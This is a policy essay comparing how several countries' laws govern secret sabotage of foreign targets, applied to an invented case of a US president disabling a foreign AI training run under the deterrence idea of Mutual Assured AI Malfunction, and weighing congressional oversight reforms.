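A new law also lets Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, disable foreign servers, but only those being used to stage cyberattacks, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. The foundation expected the law to become operational in 2027. The Daily Perspective's *Japan's October Cyber Offensive* (2026) gave 1 October 2026 as the start date for offensive operations, which is closer to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's estimate that the government would need a year and a half.

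Japan could hardly use this law to stop the training run, because nobody is using the company's servers to attack Japan. Officials might fear that the finished model would be an excellent hacker, but the law deals with attacks and the machines behind them. If someone were also using the company's servers to break into Japanese power stations, the commission could approve disabling them, which would end the training run as a side effect. The emergency exception would be hard to justify when the government had three weeks' warning.

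Germany has just allowed its foreign intelligence service, which could previously only gather information, to act as well. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, gave the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) "operational" powers, including the power to shut down the computers of state hackers who attack Germany. Rath (2026) reported in *BND und Verfassungsschutz* that the governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for the law, the far-right AfD and the Left voted against it, and the Greens abstained.

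Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told the Bundestag in September that the service had to act when no other authority could avert a serious threat. Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, also recorded Clara Bünger of the Left replying that the coalition was giving the domestic service more power while weakening control of the intelligence agencies. Warken maintained that the reform strengthened both parliamentary and independent control. The label given to an operation decides who oversees it, and Thiel (2026), in *Nachrichten-Dienst, Geheim-Polizei, Hilfs-Streitkraft?*, insisted on workable definitions of terms such as "operational capabilities" and "operational powers".

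The fullest account of the sabotage power describes a July draft, parts of which may have changed before the vote. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a German civil liberties group, explained that the BND could take active measures only against a foreign power. Officials first had to establish that the power's sustained and planned conduct was seriously endangering especially important interests. The BND's president then had to order the type and extent of the measures, which had to be necessary and proportionate. The draft prohibited deliberately targeting a person's life or health, but the group pointed out that it did not rule out killing someone by accident.

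The limit to foreign powers would probably protect the company in the invented case if it was acting on its own. If it was building the model on its government's orders, the BND would have a better argument, but would still have to show that the project already endangered Germany. The draft's official explanation listed AI among the developments that could threaten Germany's economic or social structure, but that passage was about what the BND should watch, so it would help justify spying on the company more than sabotaging it.

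It is less clear whether anyone outside the executive would have to approve such operations. The German Federal Government's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed* promised that a court-like body, the Independent Oversight Council, would approve particularly intrusive measures in advance. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* summarised the August bill as requiring the council's approval before the BND disabled state hackers' infrastructure or sabotaged weapons facilities. But the same article described the council as reviewing active measures afterwards. The timing matters because a later ruling cannot undo an operation against a training run.

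German legislators could get a vote in one situation. Under the July draft, if war or serious international tension seemed imminent, the government could declare a special emergency with the consent of the Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel. It would not have to publish the declaration, and several legal safeguards would no longer apply. The civil liberties group objected that the panel could consent by a simple majority, whereas the Bundestag needs two-thirds to declare a formal state of tension or defence. DW reported that the BND could carry out sabotage abroad in one of those formal states. The panel would vote on the emergency and not necessarily on any particular attack, but the Gang of Eight does not get even that vote.

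### Israel

Israel's prime minister directly controls Mossad, the country's foreign intelligence service. Parliament passed a law for the domestic security service, Shin Bet, in 2002 but has never passed one for Mossad, so no statute lists what Mossad may do abroad or who must approve it. A prime minister who wanted to stop the training run could use Mossad, military hackers or both.

The rules become firmer as the risk of war rises. Under Israel's Basic Law on the government, the government, or its smaller security cabinet acting for it, must approve starting a war or a military operation almost certain to lead to one. The prime minister must then notify the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, as soon as possible. Secret sabotage of a company would probably not meet that threshold, so cabinet approval would depend more on political habit and on how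 much retaliation ministers expected.

In September 2007, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria. Its security cabinet had approved the attack and left the final timing to the prime minister, the defence minister and the foreign minister. Israel did not officially admit responsibility until 2018. The reactor was not yet operating, so ministers were destroying a future capability, as they would be in the invented case. More than a dozen ministers shared the decision, which made it harder for one person to act on a forecast that nobody else had questioned, but all of them belonged to the government.

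A subcommittee of the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee oversees the secret services. It meets in private and can question their chiefs, but it has no veto, and no public rule entitles it to advance notice of a particular Mossad operation. The prime minister must also brief the leader of the opposition at least once a month. A cautious prime minister might mention the sabotage at one of those meetings, partly to share the blame if it failed.

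### China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia publishes an account of how its leaders approve sabotage abroad, so outsiders have to infer most of the process from general laws, the structure of the state and a few exposed operations.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 puts intelligence work under the Communist Party's central national security body and military intelligence under the Central Military Commission. Xi Jinping heads both. An attack on a leading American AI laboratory would probably need approval at or near that level, because it could start a confrontation between nuclear powers. Smaller operations may not need such approval. Chinese agencies use private hacking companies, such as the one in Nanjing whose domains American officials seized in August 2026. A contractor with access to a network could do serious damage before any senior leader had considered the operation.

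China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has formal powers to supervise the government. There is no public evidence that it receives reports on covert operations, and because the Communist Party controls it, it would be very unlikely to object independently. Private disagreement among officials and fear of American retaliation may still restrain Chinese leaders, but nobody outside the system can check whether such disagreement ever changes a decision.

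Russian law is more explicit about the president's role, and a 1996 law puts him in charge of the foreign intelligence services. The upper house of parliament must approve sending armed forces abroad, but it has done so in broad terms, and nothing suggests that it votes on secret sabotage. Outsiders must again infer who gives the order in a particular case. In 2016, after reviewing extensive evidence, including secret intelligence, the judge leading a British public inquiry could conclude only that President Putin had "probably approved" the 2006 killing in London of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over destructive cyberattacks, but none has stood trial in the United States.

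This difference matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction because rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects. If China's leaders can order the sabotage of an American laboratory without outside approval, the laboratory's safety depends on their judgement and their fear of the consequences. American procedures can still make the United States less likely to start an exchange of sabotage because of a bad forecast, which would be worthwhile even if no rival adopted similar procedures.

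### How the systems compare

The table covers secret sabotage by an intelligence service or, for Japan, the police. Entries for China and Russia are mostly inference.

| Country | Who decides? | Who outside the executive knows beforehand? | Could they stop it? | Who can be made to answer afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, in a written finding | Both intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight, unless the president delays notice | No | The president and the CIA, in secret, to the members who received notice |
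| United Kingdom | A secretary of state | Nobody, for the sabotage itself | No | Ministers and agencies, to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and sometimes to a parliamentary committee |
| Canada | The defence minister, with the foreign minister's consent | Nobody, for the sabotage itself | No | CSE and ministers, to NSIRA, which publishes redacted reports |
| Japan | Police or military commanders, under government direction | The independent commission, except in emergencies | Yes, by refusing approval | The police or military, to the commission |
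| Germany | The BND's president, under the July draft | Possibly the Independent Oversight Council | Yes, if the law requires its prior approval | The BND and the government, to the council and the parliamentary panel |
| Israel | The prime minister, often with senior ministers | No one by right, though the opposition leader may hear informally | No | The prime minister and Mossad, in secret, to a Knesset subcommittee |
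| China | Probably top party leaders for a major attack | Probably nobody | No known means | Officials, to the party leadership |
| Russia | Probably the president for a major attack | Probably nobody | No known means | Officials, to the president |

American rules on telling legislators are stricter than British, Canadian or Israeli ones. They also require the president to make the decision personally. No British or Canadian opposition legislator has a right to be told of an operation in time to object.

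American rules set weaker limits on what the president can approve. The covert action statute does not ban causing death or injury, although a separate executive order forbids assassination. Nor does it require the president to show that the operation is proportionate or that other methods would fail. Canadian law imposes all three limits on cyber operations by the Communications Security Establishment. Britain makes ministers reconsider every six months, and Canadian authorisations last a year at most. The United States also has no equivalent of Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which routinely publishes independent reviews of secret cyber operations, so Americans know less than Canadians about how well officials inform the person who approves them.

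The American advantage also depends on who carries out the attack. If Cyber Command does it in secret (version B), Congress may not be told beforehand, just as the British and Canadian parliaments would not be. In that case, the Canadian rules on harm and proportionality look stronger than anything in section 394. A president might avoid even the later reports by leaving the attack to an ally. If GCHQ disrupted the training run at Washington's request but without substantial American help, perhaps no legislator in either country would have a right to be told before the run failed.

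## Whether the rules can govern a standing threat to disable rival AI

Congress wrote the covert action rules for particular operations, each with a beginning and an end. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would be a lasting policy. A government would threaten for years to disable any rival project that went too far, often without knowing which project that might be. The policy would succeed if nobody ever attacked.

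Suppose the president in the invented case had announced such a policy in January 2027, two months before the forecast about the foreign company arrived. The president would have declared that the United States would not let any country hand its AI research over to AI systems working without people, and that it had the means to prevent this. The sabotage in March would then be the first test of a public threat. Members of Congress who objected when they heard about the finding would face a president with another reason to go ahead, because other governments might treat restraint as proof that the threat was a bluff.

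### Threatening and preparing without a finding

Making the threat would not require a presidential finding, because a public threat doesn't conceal the government's role and a private one is traditional diplomacy. Most of the preparation wouldn't require one either. Software written in the United States doesn't influence conditions abroad until someone uses it, and entering a company's network to learn about its work is intelligence collection rather than covert action.

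*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) treated this freedom to prepare as a reason to take deterrence seriously. Some critics of MAIM had doubted that governments would have the foresight to threaten AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, replied that cyber command "does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", since preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is its job even when little is at stake. They are probably right about how such organisations behave. But it follows that the United States could acquire the means to wreck China's leading AI projects through ordinary budgets and routine work, without any president deciding that it should.

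The policy could move from espionage to sabotage without a presidential finding. The example escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* classes stealing a model's weights as covert sabotage, one step above espionage. Under American law, the same theft could count as intelligence collection, which requires no finding.

Testing is harder to classify as preparation. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites experienced operators who said that nobody knows whether a capability is real until someone has used it against an adversary. The paper recommends that the United States actively delay Chinese AI from the start of any national project. A government that followed this advice would have to attack something to be sure it could carry out its threat, and a secret test on a foreign company's servers would need the same approval as any other sabotage.

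Congress would learn about some of the preparations. Under a 2017 intelligence directive that DeVine describes, agencies must report significant activities other than covert action, including those likely to have a major effect on foreign policy and those that the president or the National Security Council specifically directs. Agencies should generally report within 14 days of deciding that an activity qualifies. The defense committees hear every quarter about cyber tools that the military has developed as weapons, and about a fund of up to $15 million for secretly preparing for other operations. If the president put the January policy into a written directive, the intelligence committees would receive that too.

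There is also a good reason not to require a finding for every preparation. Armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, and a president who had to justify each plan personally would soon sign the paperwork without reading it.

However, each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to include in the existing reports, and the reports go to different committees. The intelligence committees might learn that the National Security Agency had entered the company's network, while the defense committees learned that Cyber Command had finished a new tool. Neither would necessarily learn that both were meant to back up the president's threat. And if the threat worked, there would be no attack to report, so Congress might never review the most important decision, which was to make the threat.

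Congress could fix much of this by requiring a report on the policy itself. Once a president threatened foreign AI projects or ordered agencies to prepare to act against them, the administration would send the intelligence and defense committees a single account of the threat, the agencies involved and the kinds of project they were preparing to disable. Reporting to both groups has a precedent, because according to DeVine they already receive quarterly briefings on the Defense Clandestine Service, which gathers intelligence for the military.

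### Announcing the policy and denying the act

A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* says each side's readiness to sabotage rival projects should be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. Yet it also recommends cyberattacks that leave few obvious signs, and points out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. Governments that followed this advice would announce the policy but conceal individual attacks.

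American law probably allows this combination, just as President Trump could publicly confirm the CIA's authority to act in Venezuela without making individual operations there overt. In the invented case, the president could repeat the January threat on television in April and refuse to discuss why the company's training run failed. The CIA's secret sabotage in Version A would still need a finding.

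A lawyer who wanted to avoid the finding might argue, weakly, that the government did not intend to hide its role. Hendrycks and Khoja suggested that if other communication failed, early acts of sabotage could be used to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. If the president wanted Beijing to guess who was responsible, the lawyer could say that the American role was meant to be "apparent", which would take the operation outside the definition. The argument is weak because the president would still be refusing to acknowledge the operation in public. It would be more tempting under an announced policy than it is now, since people would suspect the United States after any mysterious failure at a Chinese laboratory.

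Hendrycks and Khoja also wrote that deterrence does not require anyone to identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage is discouraging no matter who would carry it out. That is plausible for a company deciding whether to begin a project, but less so for one whose training run has just failed. If its engineers blame a software fault, they will try to fix it and start again. If they suspect sabotage but can't tell who did it, they won't know whose conditions to meet.

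The president could solve that problem by privately telling Beijing what the company had done wrong. But if the president had chosen limited notice, Chinese officials would then know more about the operation than most members of the House and Senate intelligence committees. The CIA would still have grounds to protect its method of entry, but hardly any to conceal the target, or the reason for attacking it, from members of Congress with a duty to oversee the agency.

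The policy also needs a threshold for attack, and critics doubt that anyone can draw a usable one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasted AI with nuclear deterrence, in which a missile launch is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, so a country can advance by steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has also criticized the idea. Its governance team's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raised the same problem and added that a threshold is useful only if other states can tell when someone has crossed it.

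Hendrycks and Khoja answered that *Superintelligence Strategy* does give a threshold, an "intelligence recursion" in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human involvement. They also denied that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that warning. Law also relies on vague words, such as "reasonable".

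Vagueness may well help to deter a rival, but the comparison with law omits the role of courts. A word like "reasonable" can constrain people because a court may later decide what it required of them. No court is likely to decide whether the company had crossed the president's line. The executive would interpret its own threat, choose the target and judge afterwards whether it had been right.

Congress could therefore approve thresholds in advance. The public warning could stay vague while a classified version specified for the intelligence committees what evidence would count, such as signs that a company had stopped using human researchers on a project. The president would then have to explain in the finding how the target met the thresholds. Without them, members would not begin arguing about what counts as dangerous until a few days before an attack.

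Writing the test would be difficult. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines were an effective way to govern AI. One participant thought that the more concrete a line became, the more "decoupled" it was from the danger behind it. Another worried that lines drawn too early could hold back useful work. MIRI still preferred early lines, based on the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can observe these more easily. But an authorisation to sabotage based on computing power could cover companies that only run a popular chatbot.

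### Keeping up with the pace of AI

In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, on its largely software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that pace, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(d/110) over d days. The table applies this formula to periods in the rules and the invented case, assuming that the trend continues.

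| Period | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for putting an emergency finding in writing | 2 | 0.02 | 1% |
| From the finding on 1 March to the planned end of the training run | 25 | 0.23 | 17% |
| One quarter, covered by a single briefing on military cyber operations | 91 | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| Review of limited notice | 180 | 1.64 | 3.1 times |
| Expiry date that the Iran-Contra investigators proposed for findings | 365 | 3.3 | 10 times |

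These figures are only a rough guide, because a model that can handle tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous, and a particular company may be ahead of the trend or behind it. Still, the figures suggest that prior notice remains practical, even if AI is advancing too fast for another part of the law. The president can tell both intelligence committees within a day or so, and even at this rate of progress, AI would change almost nothing in that time.

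The 180-day review is much slower. METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the president set that as the threshold for a dangerous foreign model, leading models would handle tasks of about 84 hours by the first review and 270 hours after a year. By then, many ordinary companies' models might have passed the original threshold. A broad finding that defined its targets this way would cover more and more of the world's AI industry even if the president never amended it.

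An expiry date would correct this better than the review, which concerns who may read the finding and doesn't change the authority to attack. If a finding against an AI project lapsed after 90 days, the president would have to decide again, using current evidence, whether the target still mattered. Britain and Canada already set expiry dates, but theirs look long for AI. So does the investigators' one-year limit, though it might have been suitable for arming rebels.

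Sources disagree about how much time officials would have to make the first decision. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. MIRI noted that others find a much faster process plausible, and that waiting until a company has set its AI researchers to work leaves almost no margin for error. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raised the possibility that a laboratory could make and use a breakthrough before rivals understood what had happened.

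If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, urgency is a poor excuse for leaving Congress out, because a president with several months could brief both full committees, answer their questions and come back with better intelligence. If a recursion took only days, neither Congress nor the executive branch could hold a serious debate once it had begun, and whoever had written the threshold beforehand would in effect have made the decision. Neither side of the dispute can be sure how long a recursion would take, which is another reason to approve thresholds in advance.

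One way to divide these decisions comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, which proposed working out which ones a few people could make at once and which needed someone more accountable to voters. The two Harrises observed that checks and balances take time, and that knowledge of sensitive decisions must stay within a small group. Their model was nuclear command, where, they wrote, officers below the president have authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances to allow a quick response, although further checks apply to them.

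That sorting was meant for control of an American superintelligence project, but it would also suit sabotage. A CIA officer might have authority to pause an operation immediately, or to keep an existing foothold in the company's network. A decision to destroy the company's finished models would go back to the president and the committees. But AI may turn a small technical step into a large strategic one faster than anyone can revise the list.

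### Judging a rival's progress from outside

A member of the Gang of Eight who hears about version A has to judge a secret claim that a foreign company is weeks from a dangerous capability. Even specialists disagree about whether outsiders can know how close a company is to such a capability.

An AI Frontiers essay described two ways American analysts could misjudge China's AI progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design because they were counting chips and data centres. The essay pointed to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which needed far less money and equipment than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A government might also spread false information to make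 its AI look weaker than it was, while a company looking for investors has a motive to make its AI look stronger.

Knowing what equipment a company has would not settle the matter. MIRI argued that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training ends. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) contrasted AI with planes and missiles, which are much easier to count, and expected rival governments to disagree about how AI had changed the balance of power.

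Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blamed the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argued that governments would worry about each other's progress with or without a policy of deterrence, and that MAIM at least encourages them to agree on inspections. MIRI considered this circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

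Who should approve an attack hardly depends on which of them is right about the cause. Until inspections exist, the evidence will come mostly from spies, and very few people will be allowed to examine it. Even good analysts could then produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous projects would be rare. Suppose they watch 20 large training runs, one of which is close to a dangerous capability. They have a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous run and a 10% chance of wrongly raising the alarm about each of the other 19. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but a president or eight busy politicians who heard only that the analysts were "90% accurate" could easily fail to realise that most of the alarms might be false.

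A few technically trained people with security clearances could help the committees a great deal by asking what the analysts had observed, how often similar forecasts had been right, and whether a harmless project would have produced the same evidence. They would need direct access to the analysts. The Harrises complained that some American AI companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears, and recommended that those overseeing a national AI project talk to its researchers constantly. Congress should be equally wary of hearing about a foreign project only from the senior officials who want to attack it.

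These advisers could have conflicts of interest. The people best able to judge a leading foreign model often work for its American competitors, or did recently, and some own shares that would gain value if the foreign company failed. Congress could require advisers to give up their holdings, or it could hire from universities and government laboratories, but people who have been away from the leading companies for a year may not know what the newest systems can do.

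### Sabotage that could lead to war

Covert action is supposed to give a president an option more forceful than diplomacy but short of war, yet sabotaging a major AI project might start a war. None of the six factors for deciding when a step needs fresh notice directly concerns the chance of military retaliation.

Specialists are divided over how large that chance is. Jacob Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and tabletop exercises described by MIRI give his view some support. Players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. MIRI's governance team acknowledged that this was a limited sample, and players in an exercise don't face the real consequences of retaliation. If real sabotage also only delayed the rival, the president would soon have to choose between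 accepting failure and trying something stronger.

Wildeford and Delaney were more worried. They noted that in 2018 the first Trump administration left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before attacking an American AI project, and the United States could hardly assume that China would be more forgiving of an American attack on a Chinese one.

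Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, described how the danger could grow as AI companies improved their security. Once secret sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, governments would have only missiles left. One might then risk nuclear war by striking a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its most advanced model there. They noted that a race to AGI would also increase the risk of nuclear escalation. Because they could not tell which risk was greater, they left open whether governments should pursue deterrence.

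Leaders might hold back. Rendall and colleagues found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially while many policymakers still regarded superintelligence as science fiction. But they also thought that a government might take the risk if it saw the rival's AI improving itself rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The forecast in the invented case would put the president in roughly that state of mind.

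American AI companies would be obvious targets for retaliation. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). *America's Superintelligence Project* warned that an attack costing about $20,000 could put multi-billion-dollar infrastructure out of action for six months. An exchange of sabotage might therefore do the country more harm than the foreign company had threatened to do. The people who would suffer, including the companies' employees and those living near their data centres, would not know that the president had exposed them to this risk.

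Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, not a rival that threatens to sabotage its project. In their view, the state's conduct can be considered an act of war, and a rival that disrupts the project may be defending itself. They expected other countries to agree as they understood the stakes. Existing law, as Corn and Jensen read it, gives this argument little support.

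Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, their argument supports giving Congress a larger role in the decision. A president who says the company's project amounts to an act of war is proposing to respond to one, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. It would be odd to justify the operation as national self-defence and then approve it under rules that let the president tell only eight members of Congress.

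Requiring Congress to vote on acts likely to start a war would answer this objection, but somebody would have to decide which acts those were. Bombing a data centre is clearly one. Secretly corrupting a training run might be another, even though it seems milder, because a rival might regard the loss of its leading project as equally serious if AI will determine which country dominates the other, as advocates of MAIM fear. Congress would probably have to use cruder tests, such as whether the target country has nuclear weapons and whether the operation would destroy equipment or permanently end the project.

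Public limits of this kind might also make rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make preventive war less likely by showing its adversaries that it would not trample them even if AI gave it the power. The paper suggests that making them slightly more confident of this might be enough to stop them attacking. A law that prevented one person from ordering the destruction of a foreign AI project could help, although Chinese leaders would have good reason to ask whether a president would obey it.

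### What the reforms would cost

Presidents usually object to wider oversight because it makes operations slower or less secret. Some of the reforms would do this much more than others.

| Reform | Cost in secrecy | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to both full intelligence committees before any sabotage of a foreign AI project | A few dozen more members know the target | A day or so |
| Technical staff with security clearances | A handful more people know | None, if Congress hires them beforehand |
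| Advance approval of thresholds | A leak could show rivals how far they can safely go | None in a crisis, but perhaps months of argument earlier |
| Findings that expire after 90 days | Very little | Officials must prepare a renewal, and an operation could lapse halfway through |
| Joint reports to the intelligence and defense committees | Well over a hundred more members could know, unless the committees limit access | None, if officials send the same report to each |
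| A vote of Congress on acts that risk war | Very high for a particular target, and low for a general rule | Days or weeks for a particular target, and none in a crisis for a general rule |

The first two are the most worthwhile for version A, because they would let people outside the executive question the forecast before the CIA acted on it. Technical staff need a committee behind them to have much influence, and without such staff the committee would have to trust the analysts on most of what matters. Both additions would increase the risk to secrecy, but withholding the method of entry would limit that risk.

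Joint reporting is harder to justify before an attack than after one, because sending the company's name to every member of six committees on 2 March would seriously risk a leak. Congress could limit early notice to members who already serve on both kinds of committee. DeVine notes that each chamber's rules provide for some overlap. The House Intelligence Committee includes one member from each House defense committee, and the Senate Intelligence Committee includes one member of each party from each Senate defense committee. The remaining members could receive the report when the operation ended. This arrangement would matter most if the president began with the CIA and then turned to Cyber Command or missiles, because at least a few members would have followed the whole sequence.

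With these reforms, the invented case might run as follows. In January the administration tells both sets of committees about its new policy, and in February the intelligence committees agree to a classified threshold. The president signs the finding on 1 March and sends it to both full intelligence committees the next day. On 3 March their technical staff question the analysts, and some members tell the president that the evidence does not meet the threshold. The CIA could still begin on 4 March, as in the original timetable, but its authority would expire on 30 May unless the president signed a new finding.

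The members would have had a fair chance to change the president's mind but no power to prevent the attack. Giving the committees a veto would invite the objection the Justice Department raised in 2010, that only a new law can bind the executive in this way. A vote of both chambers on one company's training run would avoid that objection, but the president could veto the measure, and the company would very likely hear about the debate.

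Congress could instead pass a general law in advance. It might bar agencies from spending money to destroy an AI project in a nuclear-armed country unless Congress had specifically authorised it, with an exception for stopping an attack already under way. Members could debate the law in public because it wouldn't name a target or reveal a plan. The president would probably claim that the Constitution allows some attacks despite the spending ban, but officials would have to consider the ban before helping.

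A law that gave permission in advance would need more care than one that withheld it. In 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and later presidents relied on that law to fight groups that did not yet exist when it passed. A similar law against "dangerous" foreign AI could outlast the models its supporters had in mind by decades, so it would need an expiry date at least as much as a finding would.
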